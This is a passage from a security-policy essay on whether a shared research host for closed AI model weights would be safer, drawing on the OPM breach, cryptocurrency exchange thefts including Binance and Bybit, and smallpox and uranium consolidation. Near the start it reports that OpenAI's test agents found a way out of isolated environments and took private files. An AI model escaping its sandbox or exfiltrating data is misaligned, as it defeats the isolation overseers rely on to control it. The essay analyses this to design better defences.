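Anyone on the internet can create a Hugging Face account and upload files, which the service's computers then have to process. A research host for closed weights could admit only approved users and have no internet connection, as the SL5 draft standard requires. That would block the route the attackers used to get into Hugging Face, so outsiders probably pose less danger to a properly isolated host than they did to Hugging Face.

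An isolated host could also limit outgoing data. The largest private file OpenAI reports its agents taking was 731 megabytes, less than a thousandth the size of a one-terabyte model.

But OpenAI had also tried to isolate its tests. Its agents had no direct internet access and only a narrow way to install the software they needed, yet they found a way out. Researchers at a shared host would also need outside software and data, and they would want to take their results home. Each of these exceptions to isolation would need defences strong enough to stop both a human thief and the models inside.

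## The theft of US security clearance files from the Office of Personnel Management

The hackers who broke into the US Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources department, wanted the files it kept on other agencies' staff, whereas the agents at Hugging Face left most customers' property alone. In 2014 and 2015, the hackers took background investigation data on 21.5 million people. The theft is one of the best-documented cases of many owners losing secrets held by a single organization. Some intelligence agencies had kept their own files away from OPM because they feared hackers.

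### What the files contained

OPM carried out about 90% of federal background investigations, according to GAO's *Privacy* (2010). GAO, the Government Accountability Office, audits the government for Congress.

Anyone who needs a security clearance must fill in a 127-page form. *OPM Data Breach* (Christensen, 2015) lists its contents, which include ten years of addresses and jobs, foreign contacts, debts, drug use and mental health treatment. Investigators then interview relatives, colleagues and neighbours, and may add tax returns or polygraph results. OPM's July 2015 announcement left it unclear whether the thieves had the investigators' material as well as the forms.

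A spy with one file might learn how to recruit or blackmail one official, but a spy with millions could also search for everyone with both large debts and family in a particular country, or work out what sort of applicant gets a clearance. Douglas Wise, a former deputy director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, told Foreign Policy that US agencies changed their screening in case China used the files to prepare better-disguised spies (*China Used Stolen Data to Expose CIA Operatives in Africa and Europe*).

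The files were therefore worth more together than apart. Rival AI models are largely substitutes, so a collection of weights would probably attract a spy agency less than the OPM case suggests.

### How the thieves got in

Hackers had reached OPM's network by July 2012, according to the House Oversight Committee's *Timeline of Key Events* (2016). OPM learned of an intrusion only in March 2014, from a third party. It then watched the intruder for two months, during which the intruder copied documents about the systems that held the background files.

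On 7 May 2014 a second intruder logged in with credentials OPM had issued for a contractor. OPM expelled the first intruder on 27 May without knowing about the second, who remained in the network.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| July to August 2014 | The intruder copies the background investigation data |
| December 2014 | The intruder copies personnel records |
| March 2015 | Fingerprint data apparently leaves the network |
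| 15 April 2015 | OPM reports suspicious traffic to the government's computer emergency team |
| 4 June 2015 | OPM announces the theft of 4.2 million people's personnel records |
| 9 July 2015 | OPM announces the theft of the background investigation data |

Thieves had taken the background files about eight months before a contractor noticed suspicious traffic to a web address registered under the name Steve Rogers, the real name of the comic-book hero Captain America.

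OPM kept the personnel records in a data centre run by the Interior Department, but the intruder reached them through OPM's network, so the separate building gave them little protection.

The thefts affected 22.1 million people in total, including about 3.6 million who were in both sets of stolen records, SecurityWeek reported. In September 2015, OPM raised its count of people with stolen fingerprints from 1.1 million to 5.6 million after finding archived records it hadn't previously analysed (OPM, 2015).

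James Clapper, then director of national intelligence, called China the "leading suspect". The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber Intrusion into U.S. Office of Personnel Management* also quotes him on whether American spies would take a similar opportunity: "I don't think we'd hesitate for a moment." China called the speculation about its role irresponsible and unscientific. The files don't seem to have turned up for sale among criminals, which also suggests that a spy agency took them.

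### A $7 million defence

OPM spent $7 million on cybersecurity in the 2015 fiscal year, the least of the 24 agencies listed in the House Oversight Committee's *The OPM Data Breach* (2016). The Defense Department, which accounted for the vast majority of new clearances, spent $9.1 billion, and the State Department spent $200 million.

The Defense Department has far more computers to protect, so comparing the totals exaggerates the difference. But the Small Business Administration, which is not a top target for foreign spies, also spent more than OPM, at $10 million. OPM spent about 33 cents for each person whose background data the thieves took. It had also spent $7 million in each of the two previous years, so the total did not visibly change after it discovered the intrusion in March 2014. Its first contract for credit monitoring and identity protection, which covered only the 4.2 million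 people in the personnel records, cost $20 million, nearly three times that annual spending.

OPM started rebuilding its network in 2014, at an estimated cost of $93 million. Michael Esser, who led audits for OPM's internal watchdog, the inspector general, told the Senate that the estimate left out the cost of moving about 50 major systems to the new network, which would probably be the most expensive part. OPM had identified funding for only $26 million.

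The watchdog had been reporting serious weaknesses since 2007. Esser (2015), in *IT Spending and Data Security at OPM*, described what its 2014 audit found:

- OPM had no accurate list of its own servers and databases.
- None of its 47 major applications required staff to log in with a government identity card, so a username and password could be enough.
- Eleven of the 47 systems were running without a valid security authorisation. Two of them belonged to the office that handled background investigations.
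- Two more of the eleven hosted over 65% of the systems OPM ran itself, so a flaw in either could expose many others.

For years OPM had left security to the offices that used each system. Someone who processed retirement applications might also have been responsible for the software's security, with no training in it. OPM began moving this work to specialists in 2012, but Esser thought the network was still too fragmented to defend easily.

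These were mostly basic failures. The *Cyber Aware Case Study* from ODNI, the office that oversees US intelligence agencies, concludes that requiring a second proof of identity would have stopped the attackers from keeping their access. The House Oversight Committee called the breach preventable and blamed OPM's leaders for ignoring repeated warnings.

The committee's Republican staff wrote that report. The committee's senior Democrat, Elijah Cummings, objected that it didn't properly account for the contractors involved in OPM's security, according to The Intercept's *OPM Spent Less Than Nearly All Other Federal Agencies on Cybersecurity* (2016). His objection is fair as to who deserves the blame, since the second intruder used a contractor's login, but it doesn't make OPM's defences look any better.

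### Why the keeper spent so little

OPM would have paid for better security out of its own budget, but most of the benefit would have gone to other agencies and the people in the files, because most of the harm from a theft would fall on them.

Esser told the Senate that no law or directive penalised agencies for failing federal security requirements. The inspector general recommended that OPM consider shutting down the systems that lacked authorisation, but OPM shut down none of them. Doing so could have delayed investigations, and Congress had set a target of 60 days, on average, for the fastest 90% of clearance decisions. OPM's director, Katherine Archuleta, resigned in July 2015, after the files had been stolen.

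The invented spending curve from the earlier section on a single Western AI project shows how much this could matter. A shared host that bore the whole $7.5 billion loss of its three models would spend about $163 million a year, leaving a 2.3% risk of theft. If the host bears only 10% of the loss, its own costs are lowest when it spends $45 million, and the risk rises to 7.3%. If it bears 1%, it spends about $7 million and the risk is 23%. (The match with OPM's real budget is a coincidence.)

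Separate hosts would also have a weak incentive to protect the weights. Suppose three outside hosts hold one model each and also bear 10% of the loss. On the same curve, each spends about $22 million and has a 12.6% annual risk of theft. Together they lose an average of 0.38 models a year, compared with 0.22 at the shared host. The weak incentive is therefore a reason to be wary of any outside host, but it doesn't favour several hosts over one. A developer guarding its own weights bears much more of the loss.

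A contract that made the host pay for stolen models would give developers only limited protection, because a claim of $7.5 billion would bankrupt a non-profit research organisation. Developers would get more protection from the right to inspect the host and remove their weights if they didn't like what they found.

The owners of OPM's files seem to have had little such power, and those with the most expertise made little use of their influence. Wittes (2015) argued in *Breach of Trust, OPM, and the Intelligence Community* that the intelligence agencies deserved more blame than OPM. They had recognised the danger of collecting personnel records in one place, yet apparently protected their own files without helping to secure OPM's.

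### The files that stayed elsewhere

In 2004 Congress ordered the government to create a single database of security clearances. GAO's *Personnel Security Clearances* (2010) reports that officials decided against it because of concerns about privacy, security and who owned the data. Some warned that combining several systems would increase the threat from hackers. The intelligence agencies kept their own classified database, Scattered Castles. The CIA also ran its own background checks instead of using OPM, according to Krebs on Security (2016).

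The separation may have been weakening by the time of the theft. The Daily Beast's *Spies Warned Feds About OPM Mega-Hack Danger* describes a 2014 intelligence report on preparations to load OPM's clearance records into the classified database Scattered Castles. After the breach, a US official denied any connection between Scattered Castles and the hack but wouldn't say whether the database was physically linked to OPM's system. Copying records into Scattered Castles wouldn't necessarily give an intruder access to it, though a two-way connection might.

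If the official was right, storing the CIA's files elsewhere kept them from being stolen but didn't fully protect the people in them. The OPM files included background checks on State Department employees, and CIA officers abroad often pose as diplomats. A spy could compare the files with a list of embassy staff and look for anyone without a file. If 180 of an embassy's 200 American staff had files at OPM, the spy would have only 20 people to watch.

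The CIA withdrew officers from the Beijing embassy as a precaution, according to current and former officials quoted in HeraldNet's *CIA pulled officers from Beijing after breach of federal personnel records*. The director of national intelligence later denied this. CNN (2015) reported that staff of the National Security Agency and the Defense Intelligence Agency in China were also at risk of exposure.

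The extent of the damage from the theft is uncertain. Three former officials told Foreign Policy that from around 2013 Chinese intelligence was quickly identifying undercover CIA officers as they arrived in Africa and Europe, probably by combining stolen sets of data. But the House committee dates the theft of OPM's background files to the summer of 2014, so those files can't explain the earliest cases, though stolen travel records might.

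In *The OPM Hack*, Knake thought the harm was manageable. He argued that the CIA should have prepared for such an obvious comparison, and that the comparison couldn't expose officers who weren't posing as government employees. He also thought the danger of blackmail was overstated, because he knew of only one American case since the Second World War in which blackmail had played a part. Clapper was more pessimistic and told senators that the theft would be useful to China for years.

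Holding some assets apart should work better for model weights than it did for clearance files. If four developers use a shared host and a fifth stays out, a thief who steals the four models learns nothing about the fifth model's weights. The fifth model's existence is not a secret, so its absence from the host reveals nothing.

When one developer stays out, the developers who remain can still end up less secure. The absent developer may have the most valuable model and the best security staff, which would give it the strongest reason to demand good defences and the most ability to check them. The host would then have to do without its help, much as OPM had to do without the intelligence agencies' help.

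### A richer keeper

In June 2016, OPM told the House committee that all its users now had to give two proofs of identity to log in. A year later, GAO found that OPM was still behind on that requirement, on limiting access to only the staff who needed it, and on checking contractors' security, according to Nextgov's *After Huge Hack, OPM Still Hasn't Learned Its Lesson* (2017).

Both accounts could be true. In 2014, more than 95% of OPM's workstations required an identity card to reach the network, but none of its major applications required one. A developer relying on a host's own progress reports could easily miss a difference like that.

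The later audits suggest slow improvement. The OPM Office of the Inspector General (2018) still considered security management a serious weakness, as it had every year since 2007. By November 2025, ten years after the theft, OPM had strong login controls, but the OPM Office of the Inspector General (2025) found that the agency still lacked some of the basics, including a complete inventory of its software and standard security settings for some of its systems.

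By then, OPM no longer ran the background investigations. In 2016 the government created a new bureau for them and made the Defense Department responsible for its computer systems, and in 2019 it moved the investigations to the department. The House committee asked in its 2016 report what would happen to the network OPM had just built for this work. OPM was spending tens of millions of dollars to run its old and new networks side by side. Transferring sensitive data to a new agency can therefore make security harder for a while, because staff have to defend two sets of systems at once.

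The main reason to expect better security from the Defense Department is that most clearances are for its own staff and contractors, so it would bear much more of the loss from a theft than the Office of Personnel Management did. Smaller agencies still have to trust it with their files. The department's bigger budget is probably less important, because the total is a poor guide to how much it will spend on this system, and Microsoft's failure with its signing key shows that a rich organization can neglect a basic precaution.

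A group of AI developers could copy this arrangement by letting the developer with the most valuable model run the shared host, but the others would presumably refuse to hand their weights to a competitor.

### What would be different for weights

Like OPM, a research host would have a main job other than security. Its funders would probably judge it by how many studies it supported and how quickly researchers got access, so its managers could face the same temptation to keep an insecure system running.

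Closing the host would be much easier, though, because a developer could run its business without a research copy of its weights, whereas OPM needed its systems to keep the government's hiring going. Even OPM took its online form system down in late June 2015 after finding a flaw, and restored it on 23 July. Stopping work at a host for a month would only delay some papers.

Developers also have more choice than the people in OPM's files, who had to hand over their histories to get a job. Only a few developers would deposit weights, each with its own security experts, and any of them could refuse to take part until the host met its conditions. It is less certain that they would use that power. Suppose a thorough inspection costs $3 million and lowers each of five developers' expected losses by $2 million. No developer would pay for it alone, but all five would gain by splitting the bill, so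 they would need to agree to do so before depositing anything.

Stolen weights would also lose their value much sooner than the OPM data. Michael Hayden, a former CIA director, said the data would remain useful to China until the people in it "age off", and people can't change their fingerprints. Most stolen weights would be out of date within a year. A dangerous unreleased model could still do great harm in that time. OPM took roughly eight months to notice that the background files had been stolen, and a similar delay would cover most of that year.

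## Thefts from cryptocurrency exchanges

Thieves have taken billions of dollars from cryptocurrency exchanges, even though an exchange has a much stronger reason to protect its customers' property than OPM had to protect the files it kept on other agencies' staff. Customers expect an exchange to repay them after a theft, and it may go bankrupt if it can't, whereas OPM bore little of the harm when hackers stole those files.

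An exchange is a company where people buy, sell and store digital currencies such as bitcoin. Each holding has a private key, a long secret number that lets anyone who knows it transfer the coins. Online storage (a "hot wallet") keeps keys on internet-connected computers, so the exchange can pay out withdrawals quickly. Offline storage (a "cold wallet") keeps them on devices with no internet connection.

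Exchanges resemble a shared host for model weights more closely than OPM does. They hold digital secrets for many owners, and state-backed hackers spend months trying to reach them. Transfers also appear on a public ledger, the blockchain, so researchers can count many of the thefts, which they can't do for model weights.

### From Mt. Gox to Bybit

In February 2014 Mt. Gox, a Tokyo exchange that had once handled most of the world's bitcoin trading, filed for bankruptcy protection. It said it had lost about 850,000 bitcoins, then worth nearly $500 million, though it later found 200,000 of them. Independent investigators concluded that thieves had copied the keys to its online wallet in 2011 and drained the wallet over about two years. In 2023 the US Justice Department charged two Russian men with the hack.

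Mt. Gox was a small company that apparently didn't compare the coins it held with the coins it owed, so thieves could keep stealing from it for years. Like the OPM breach, the case shows the risk of using a careless custodian but is weak evidence against using a well-run one.

Bybit, an exchange based in Dubai, had much better defences. It kept much of its ether, the second-largest digital currency, in an offline wallet, and several people had to approve each transfer. The thieves took over the computer of a developer at Safe, which supplied the software Bybit used for approvals, and altered the web page that Bybit's signers saw. On 21 February 2025 the signers approved what looked like a routine transfer and gave the thieves control of the wallet.

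The Block's *Crypto hacks hit $3.4 billion in 2025, attacks on individual wallets rise* (2025) puts the loss at $1.5 billion. Fortune (2025) reported that the FBI quickly blamed North Korea and a hacking group the bureau calls TraderTraitor.

Bybit's signers were supposed to check one another, but they all relied on the same web page, so attackers deceived them all by altering it. Separate hosts would run the same risk if they shared access software. Requiring two approvals would give a host little protection if both approvers read the request on the same compromised screen.

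### The campaign against Binance

Binance, the world's largest exchange, lost about $6.3 billion on 29 October 2026, roughly four times what Bybit lost. *The $6.4 Billion Binance Exploit* (2026), by Chainalysis, a company that traces stolen coins, calls it the largest cryptocurrency theft in history.

Binance had a large security operation. According to the OECD's *Binance's AI Systems Block Billions in Crypto Scams and Fraud* (2026), it used more than 100 AI models, which blocked $10.53 billion in risky funds between the start of 2025 and March 2026. These tools mostly protected customers from scams, but the thieves targeted Binance's engineers. Neither Binance nor Bybit appears to have published its security budget, so nobody can compare their spending with OPM's $7 million.

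Greig (2026), in *Binance CEO says ‘months-long campaign’ led to $6.3 billion theft*, describes what the company's own investigation found. In June, an engineer who wanted a popular AI coding tool downloaded malicious software. The security team caught it and replaced the computer, but by then the hackers had gathered useful information about the engineer and the rest of the development team. In September, a second engineer interviewed for a fake job and downloaded a test assignment containing malicious code, which Binance's security software missed.

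On 20 October the hackers spread from that engineer's computer to two others. Nine days later they reached the tools that manage Binance's wallets and used stolen logins to make an internal signing service approve transfers. They first moved out almost $400 million. Binance noticed and began to investigate, but the hackers then took another $1.4 billion in bitcoin and used other mechanisms for about 50 more transactions. The total came to $6.34 billion.

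Binance and other platforms froze about $2.85 billion of the stolen cryptocurrency. Binance said it lost valuable time because it had to work out, during the theft, how to cancel the hackers' access. 品傳媒's *Coinbase稱逾99%客戶資產存冷錢包 幣安駭案後強調未受波及* (2026) reports that the thieves had set up permissions on the Ethereum blockchain that bypassed the normal withdrawal process and stayed valid after Binance suspended withdrawals. Before accepting any weights, a research host would need to practise shutting off every route to them.

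The day after the theft, Binance said in its *Security Incident Update* that it had found no evidence that any private key had leaked. If that is still right, the thieves never had the keys but controlled a system that was allowed to use them. A research host would have similar systems, which load weights for approved experiments. Encrypting the stored weights won't protect them from an intruder who can send commands to those systems.

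The FBI blamed North Korea for this theft too (Radcliffe, *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft*). There is also evidence on the blockchain, where Chainalysis found that coins from Binance had mixed with coins stolen from another exchange, Bitget, a few weeks earlier (이, 2026, *전 세계 코인 해킹 피해 89%가 북한 연관…5년간 18조원 탈취 추정*). North Korea denied any role.

### Binance's own AI tool

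Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, argues in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the only new thing about the attack was an AI tool belonging to Binance, which the hackers used on 20 October to help them reach the two other engineers' computers. Segal said the rest of the attack didn't require a model. It relied on old methods, including a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused logins and an overly broad permission to deploy software.

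Cybore sells a system for detecting suspicious activity in video calls, so Segal has a commercial interest in raising concern about fake interviews, but the argument about the AI tool doesn't depend on that. An assistant with access to many employees' code or computers gives hackers a convenient way to get from one employee to the next. It is less clear how much the tool mattered at Binance, because the hackers had also stolen logins and might have reached the other computers without it.

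Staff at a shared host would probably want AI assistants too. If a single assistant had access to every developer's weights, an intruder could use it to move between areas that the host had otherwise kept separate. Giving each developer's area its own assistant, with its own login, would avoid this.

Segal also points out that an employee who suspects that a job interview was a trap has a reason to keep quiet, because reporting it means admitting to looking for another job. Segal recommends that companies promise in advance not to punish anyone who comes forward. A research host would need such a promise even more than Binance did, because many of its visitors would be junior researchers on short contracts, who apply for jobs constantly and may have to run a stranger's code as part of an interview. Segal recommends running that code on a disposable virtual machine, never on a work computer.

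### What 57 failed attempts were worth

Binance says it stopped 57 separate North Korean attempts during 2026. Counting the one that succeeded, it blocked more than 98% of the attempts it has reported, but still lost $6.3 billion. If each of 58 independent attempts had a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one worked would be 44%. To keep that below 5%, Binance would have had to hold each attempt's chance of success to less than 0.09%.

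The attempts probably weren't independent, because the hackers learned from failed ones. The June attack gave them information about the developers, and they tricked another engineer three months later. They were also willing to wait once inside. EconoTimes' *SEAL Dates Binance Intrusion to September, About Eight Weeks Before Breach* (2026) reports that the Security Alliance, a group that responds to cryptocurrency hacks, dates the intrusion to about eight weeks before the theft.

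A shared host that looked valuable enough could face a campaign like this. It is harder to tell whether separate hosts would avoid one, because there is no similar count of attempts against smaller exchanges.

### Whether thieves ignore smaller targets

State-backed thieves have become more important. Chainalysis estimates that North Korea's share of global cryptocurrency hacking losses rose from 15% in 2021 to about 89% in 2026. Its average haul per attack rose from $51 million to $186 million. Even before the Binance theft, the security firm CertiK had concluded that North Korea was carrying out fewer attacks and choosing the most valuable targets, according to Modern Consensus' *North Korean Hackers ‘Industrialized’ Crypto Theft*.

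This looks like strong support for the claim that a larger prize attracts more capable attackers, but the average for 2026 is misleading. TRM Labs' *North Korea Has Stolen USD 12.8 Billion in Crypto* puts the country's thefts that year at $7.4 billion. At $186 million each, that would be about 40 attacks. But four of them account for almost the whole sum:

| Platform | Reported loss in 2026 |
|---|---|
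| Binance | $6.34 billion |
| Bitget | $387 million |
| KelpDAO | Nearly $300 million |
| Drift | $290 million |

The other 36 or so attacks must have taken very little, though these figures are rough because the tracing firms count differently. Excluding Binance, the average theft would be under $30 million, lower than in 2021.

Drift lost less than a twentieth of what Binance did, yet Greig describes another sophisticated operation, in which the suspected North Korean hackers set up fake companies. Such hackers can pursue several targets in a year. Dividing five models among five hosts might make each host less attractive than a shared one, but it probably wouldn't make any of them too small for a state to target.

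### Large losses and loss rates

A few thefts account for most of the money that exchanges lose. The Block reports that the three largest made up 69% of losses from exchanges and other services in 2025. *Crypto Hacks Reach $8.7B in 2026, Outpacing Revenue* (Basis Desk, 2026) cites an estimate by the investment firm ARK that hackers had stolen $8.7 billion in 2026 by early November. Binance's losses would be about 73% of that. Basis Desk uses AI to write its articles, but the total roughly fits separate estimates of how much North Korea stole and what share of all losses that was.

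The pattern holds over a longer period. Chainalysis's total for 2021 to October 2026 is $22.3 billion, and more than a quarter of it came from Binance in a single day.

These shares don't prove that large exchanges have worse security. Suppose one exchange holds a third of all customers' coins and is as safe as its rivals. Over many decades it would account for about a third of the losses, but in a year when thieves robbed it, it might account for nearly all of them. According to Chainalysis, in an article carried by Asia Times, thieves rarely steal private keys from large services but take enormous sums when they do. Such thefts made up 88% of losses in the first quarter of 2025, even though the services had professional security teams.

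A fair comparison would divide the losses by the value of the coins at risk. Bybit said it held about $20 billion of customers' assets, so it lost roughly 7% of them, while Mt. Gox lost most of what it had. Nobody has a reliable total for the coins held by people who keep their own keys. Bitcoinist's *Crypto Crime Escalates* reports that thieves took $1.5 billion from individuals in 2024 and $713 million in 2025. There were 158,000 incidents in 2025, with an average loss of about $4,500. The Binance theft took as much as thefts from individuals would in nearly nine years at the 2025 rate.

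Subtracting individuals' losses from each year's total gives the amount that services lost. Dividing that amount by the year's total gives the share of all coins that services would have to hold for their customers to have lost the same proportion of their money as individuals did.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2025 without Bybit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen from individuals | $1.5 billion | $0.7 billion | $0.7 billion |
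| Stolen from exchanges and other services | $1.9 billion | $2.7 billion | $1.2 billion |
| Share of coins services must hold for equal loss rates | 56% | 79% | 63% |

Services probably held much less than 79% of all coins in 2025, because many people and companies keep their own keys. If so, coins in pooled storage were more likely to be stolen that year than coins whose owners kept their own keys. But thefts from individuals are easier to miss, and the figures exclude coins lost when people forget or destroy their keys. The figures also combine exchanges with lending services and other software platforms, which have different weaknesses.

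The data therefore can't show whether pooled storage is safer, and they are even less useful for choosing between one shared host and five separate ones. The closest equivalent to that choice would be a comparison of losses as a share of holdings at large and small exchanges, but there seems to be no published series. Individuals who hold their own keys are more like research groups with their own copies of a model, and the LLaMA leak is already evidence against that arrangement.

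### Offline storage and caps on holdings

Exchanges have moved most of their coins offline. EconoTimes' *92.80% of Identified Exchange Bitcoin (BTC) Reserves Are Held in Cold Wallets* (2026) reports that the offline share of exchanges' identified bitcoin rose from about 36% at the start of 2020 to 92.8% in November 2026. South Korea requires exchanges to keep at least 80% offline. At the end of September, according to 品傳媒, the Korean exchange Upbit kept 99.17% offline and Coinone, another Korean exchange, kept 85%. A thief who emptied every online wallet would take 15% of the coins at Coinone and less than 1% at Upbit.

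The American exchange Coinbase says it keeps more than 99% of customers' assets offline, limits withdrawals and can halt the signing of transfers. It also divides each key among several parties, who can sign together without assembling the whole key. Split-key control of model weights would use a similar idea.

Offline storage failed at Bybit because people still had to approve transfers out of it, and the thieves deceived them. A single wallet held about $1.5 billion. If Bybit had capped each wallet at $100 million, the same false approval would have cost it at least 93% less. Caps would probably have helped less at Binance, where the hackers made more than 50 transactions. A cap on each wallet has little effect if one set of logins can empty the wallets one after another, so the cap needs to apply to the total that a single person or system can open.

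A research host could cap the number of models in use at once. Suppose it has five models, keeps four encrypted and offline, and changes the one in use every month. A thief who got in for a day could usually reach only one model. A thief who stayed for eight weeks, as at Binance, could copy two or three, or all five if the host changed models every week. The cap works only if the host finds intruders faster than it changes models. It would also prevent experiments that need two companies' models to run at the same time.

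Limiting the number of depositors would be simpler. The host could refuse a sixth developer until it had strengthened its defences, which would keep the value of the stored weights from growing faster than their protection. A non-profit host might find this easier than an exchange, which has a commercial reason not to turn customers away.

### Coins add up, and their owners miss them

Rival AI models can partly substitute for one another, so a thief gains less from stealing a second model than from stealing more coins. Extrapolating from exchange thefts therefore probably overestimates how much each additional developer makes a shared facility more attractive to thieves.

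However, a theft of coins shows up in an exchange's balances. Binance noticed the theft after the first transfers and, with other companies, froze about 45% of the total. By 4 November it had replaced about 98% of the missing assets. A host whose models had been copied would have no missing balance to alert it, and it would have nothing to freeze or replace.

Even missing coins can go unnoticed if nobody counts them, as happened at Mt. Gox. But a host that limits outgoing data would have one advantage over an exchange, because a short signed message can move $1.4 billion in bitcoin, while a one-terabyte model could take years to send out under the limit.

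## Bringing smallpox virus and weapons uranium to fewer sites

Cryptocurrency exchanges pool coins for customers' convenience, but governments have sometimes moved dangerous material to fewer places specifically to make it safer. The World Health Organization (WHO) did this with the smallpox virus, and the US Energy Department has been doing it with uranium and plutonium that could be used in nuclear weapons. Both also tried to get rid of the stocks held elsewhere, whereas a research host for AI models can't get rid of the developers' own copies.

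### From about 75 laboratories to two

Smallpox stopped spreading naturally in October 1977, but laboratories around the world still stored the virus. According to *Potential Sources for a Return of Smallpox*, a chapter in WHO's history of the eradication, the organisation began in 1975 to ask governments and the directors of 823 virus laboratories whether they had any. About 75 laboratories did, often just so they could compare it with a suspicious sample from a patient.

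In May 1976 the World Health Assembly, where WHO's member states vote, urged laboratories to destroy their smallpox virus if they didn't need it. Fifty-seven laboratories had agreed by July 1977 to destroy theirs or hand it over.

Accidents helped persuade the remaining laboratories to give up their smallpox virus. A laboratory worker in London caught smallpox in 1973, and two hospital visitors then caught it and died, according to the campaign group Third World Network. In 1978, ten months after the last natural case, a laboratory in Birmingham, England, was the source of another outbreak. By the end of 1979, five of the eight European laboratories that still had the virus had given it up.

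| End of year | 1977 | 1978 | 1979 | 1980 | 1981 | 1982 | 1983 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratories known to hold smallpox virus | 18 | 13 | 7 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 2 |

The last two smallpox virus stocks were at the Centers for Disease Control (CDC) in Atlanta and a research institute in Moscow. In 1994, Russia moved its stock to VECTOR, a laboratory in Siberia, according to the Institute of Medicine's *Assessment of Future Scientific Needs for Live Variola Virus* (1999).

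To illustrate with an invented figure, if each laboratory had a 0.5% chance per year of losing virus to a thief or an accident, and these risks were independent, 75 laboratories would have a 31% chance per year of at least one loss. Two would have a 1% chance. The yearly risk at each of the two would have to rise to 17% to match the combined risk of the 75, so it would hardly matter if the remaining laboratories became somewhat more attractive to thieves.

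Keeping the virus in one place also adds little to what a thief can gain. Anyone with one live sample and a suitable laboratory can grow more, so robbing both repositories would be only slightly more useful than robbing one. In this respect smallpox is more like AI models, which are largely substitutes for one another, than like coins.

### Why two repositories still exist

During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union probably would not have trusted each other with the world's only stock of smallpox virus, so two sites, Atlanta and Moscow, may have been the fewest politically possible. AI developers in rival countries would probably refuse to share a facility for the same reason.

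The need for a spare copy is a weaker explanation, because a repository can keep its own spare. The CDC stores its 360 distinct samples in two freezers, one of them a back-up. One of the CDC's long-term repository freezers failed in April 2021, according to a WHO committee report reproduced in *One of the CDC's repository freezers for variola virus (smallpox) collection*. Staff moved the samples to another freezer and returned them in August.

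WHO has to inspect both repositories every two years and publish the results with sensitive details removed. WHO (2026) found nothing at the CDC that spring that needed immediate correction, though it asked for a plan to address lesser issues. Inspections have sometimes been late. According to WHO's *Variola virus repository safety inspections*, more than four and a half years passed between the inspections of VECTOR in early 2019 and October 2023, perhaps because of the pandemic.

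Inspectors usually visit after a laboratory has shut down and decontaminated its rooms for annual maintenance. They can enter areas that are normally hard to reach, but they can't watch staff handle live virus. Developers that deposit weights at a research host would want to inspect it once with the machines open and once on an ordinary working day.

WHO's expert committee has repeatedly recommended destroying the remaining virus, proposing dates of October 1987 and later June 1996. The World Health Assembly postponed the decision to 1999. That year, five of the committee's nine members voted for immediate destruction, two for destruction after a five-year review and two for keeping the virus indefinitely. According to MPR News' *Smallpox virus found in unsecured NIH lab* (2014), WHO again declined to order destruction in May 2014. WHO reported in 2025 that member states wanted research on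 treatments and vaccines to continue.

The security case for destroying the virus is that nobody could then steal it and it couldn't escape. The Institute of Medicine adds that many people expected an international agreement on destruction to make a deliberate release less likely. But such an agreement wouldn't remove hidden or forgotten stocks. If a terrorist used one of those, doctors would want drugs and vaccines already tested against the real virus. American government advisers therefore recommended in the 1990s eventually destroying the virus, but only after a short research programme. They added that if the government couldn't give the research enough priority to finish it in three to five years, this would show that neither the research nor the virus was necessary.

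A research host should follow the same rule and delete any model that nobody has an approved experiment for. The argument for keeping a stock just in case is much weaker for weights than for smallpox, because the developer can send another copy whenever a researcher needs one.

Destroying the virus has also become less final. WHO's historians wrote in the 1980s that molecular biologists could, with considerable effort, rebuild it from cloned pieces of its DNA. WHO's rules from 1994 let other laboratories request pieces for research, but therefore bar them from holding more than 20% of the genome at one time.

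### Six vials in a cardboard box

On 1 July 2014, a government scientist clearing out a shared cold-storage room at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) in Bethesda, Maryland, found 12 cardboard boxes that belonged to nobody there. The Food and Drug Administration, whose laboratories used the room, reported that the boxes held 327 sealed glass vials, six of them labeled as smallpox virus (FDA, 2016).

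The vials dated from between 1946 and 1964, so the official count of two locations had been wrong for about 30 years. Tests confirmed smallpox DNA in the vials, according to Scientific American's *Vials of Smallpox Virus Found Unsecured at NIH*, and Relias Media's *Live smallpox long forgotten at the NIH* described the virus as live. The CDC destroyed all six vials in February 2015 while WHO officials watched.

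No single person had been responsible for everything in the room. The FDA hadn't made a complete inventory of its laboratories in 1980, after smallpox was eradicated, or in 2003, when the government introduced stricter rules for dangerous microbes. After the discovery, staff took about five hours to contact the NIH official in charge of such material. One of them then carried the boxes by hand to another building.

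Other stocks had been forgotten too. Laboratories in California and Tanzania turned out to have the virus in 1979. WHO could count only the stocks that laboratories knew about, and several others found the virus after telling WHO in good faith that they had none.

Five forgotten stocks, each with the same invented 0.5% yearly risk, would raise the chance of a loss from 1% to 3.4%. Most of the remaining risk would come from unguarded places. But 3.4% is only about a ninth of the original 31%, so gathering the virus in two places would be well worth doing even if the search missed a few stocks.

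Forgotten weights are probably less dangerous than forgotten virus in one way, because they lose most of their value within a year or so, while the Maryland vials still caused alarm after half a century. But a thief would have had to enter the building to take the vials, whereas someone anywhere in the world might be able to steal an old copy of a model from a researcher's networked computer.

### Ten uranium sites that became eight

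The Energy Department has found it much harder to reduce the number of places that hold weapons-usable material. GAO's *Securing U.S. Nuclear Material* (2007) counted ten sites in eight states and described a plan to cut them to five, partly to save money. The department expected to spend $464 million over eight years securing and storing the material at Lawrence Livermore laboratory in California, and more than $800 million by 2018 on storage at Hanford, in Washington state.

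After nearly two years, the committee in charge had drafted only two of its eight plans. Its leadership had changed, nobody was sure who had to approve the plans, and it had initially lacked good data on how much material each site held. The department objected that GAO hadn't given it enough credit for its progress. Ten years later, GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2017) listed eight sites. Only Livermore and Sandia had dropped off since the earlier list, though the 2017 list also included sites with somewhat smaller quantities.

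WHO cut the number of laboratories holding smallpox virus from about 75 to two in eight years, partly because a laboratory can destroy a vial of virus in a steriliser. The Energy Department had about 50 tonnes of plutonium and 375 tonnes of highly enriched uranium that it no longer needed for weapons, and disposing of such material requires special plants. Adapting one building to process a less common type of uranium would cost about $433 million, including security. Model weights are much easier to destroy than virus or uranium, if everyone who has a copy is willing to delete it.

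### The storage building at Y-12

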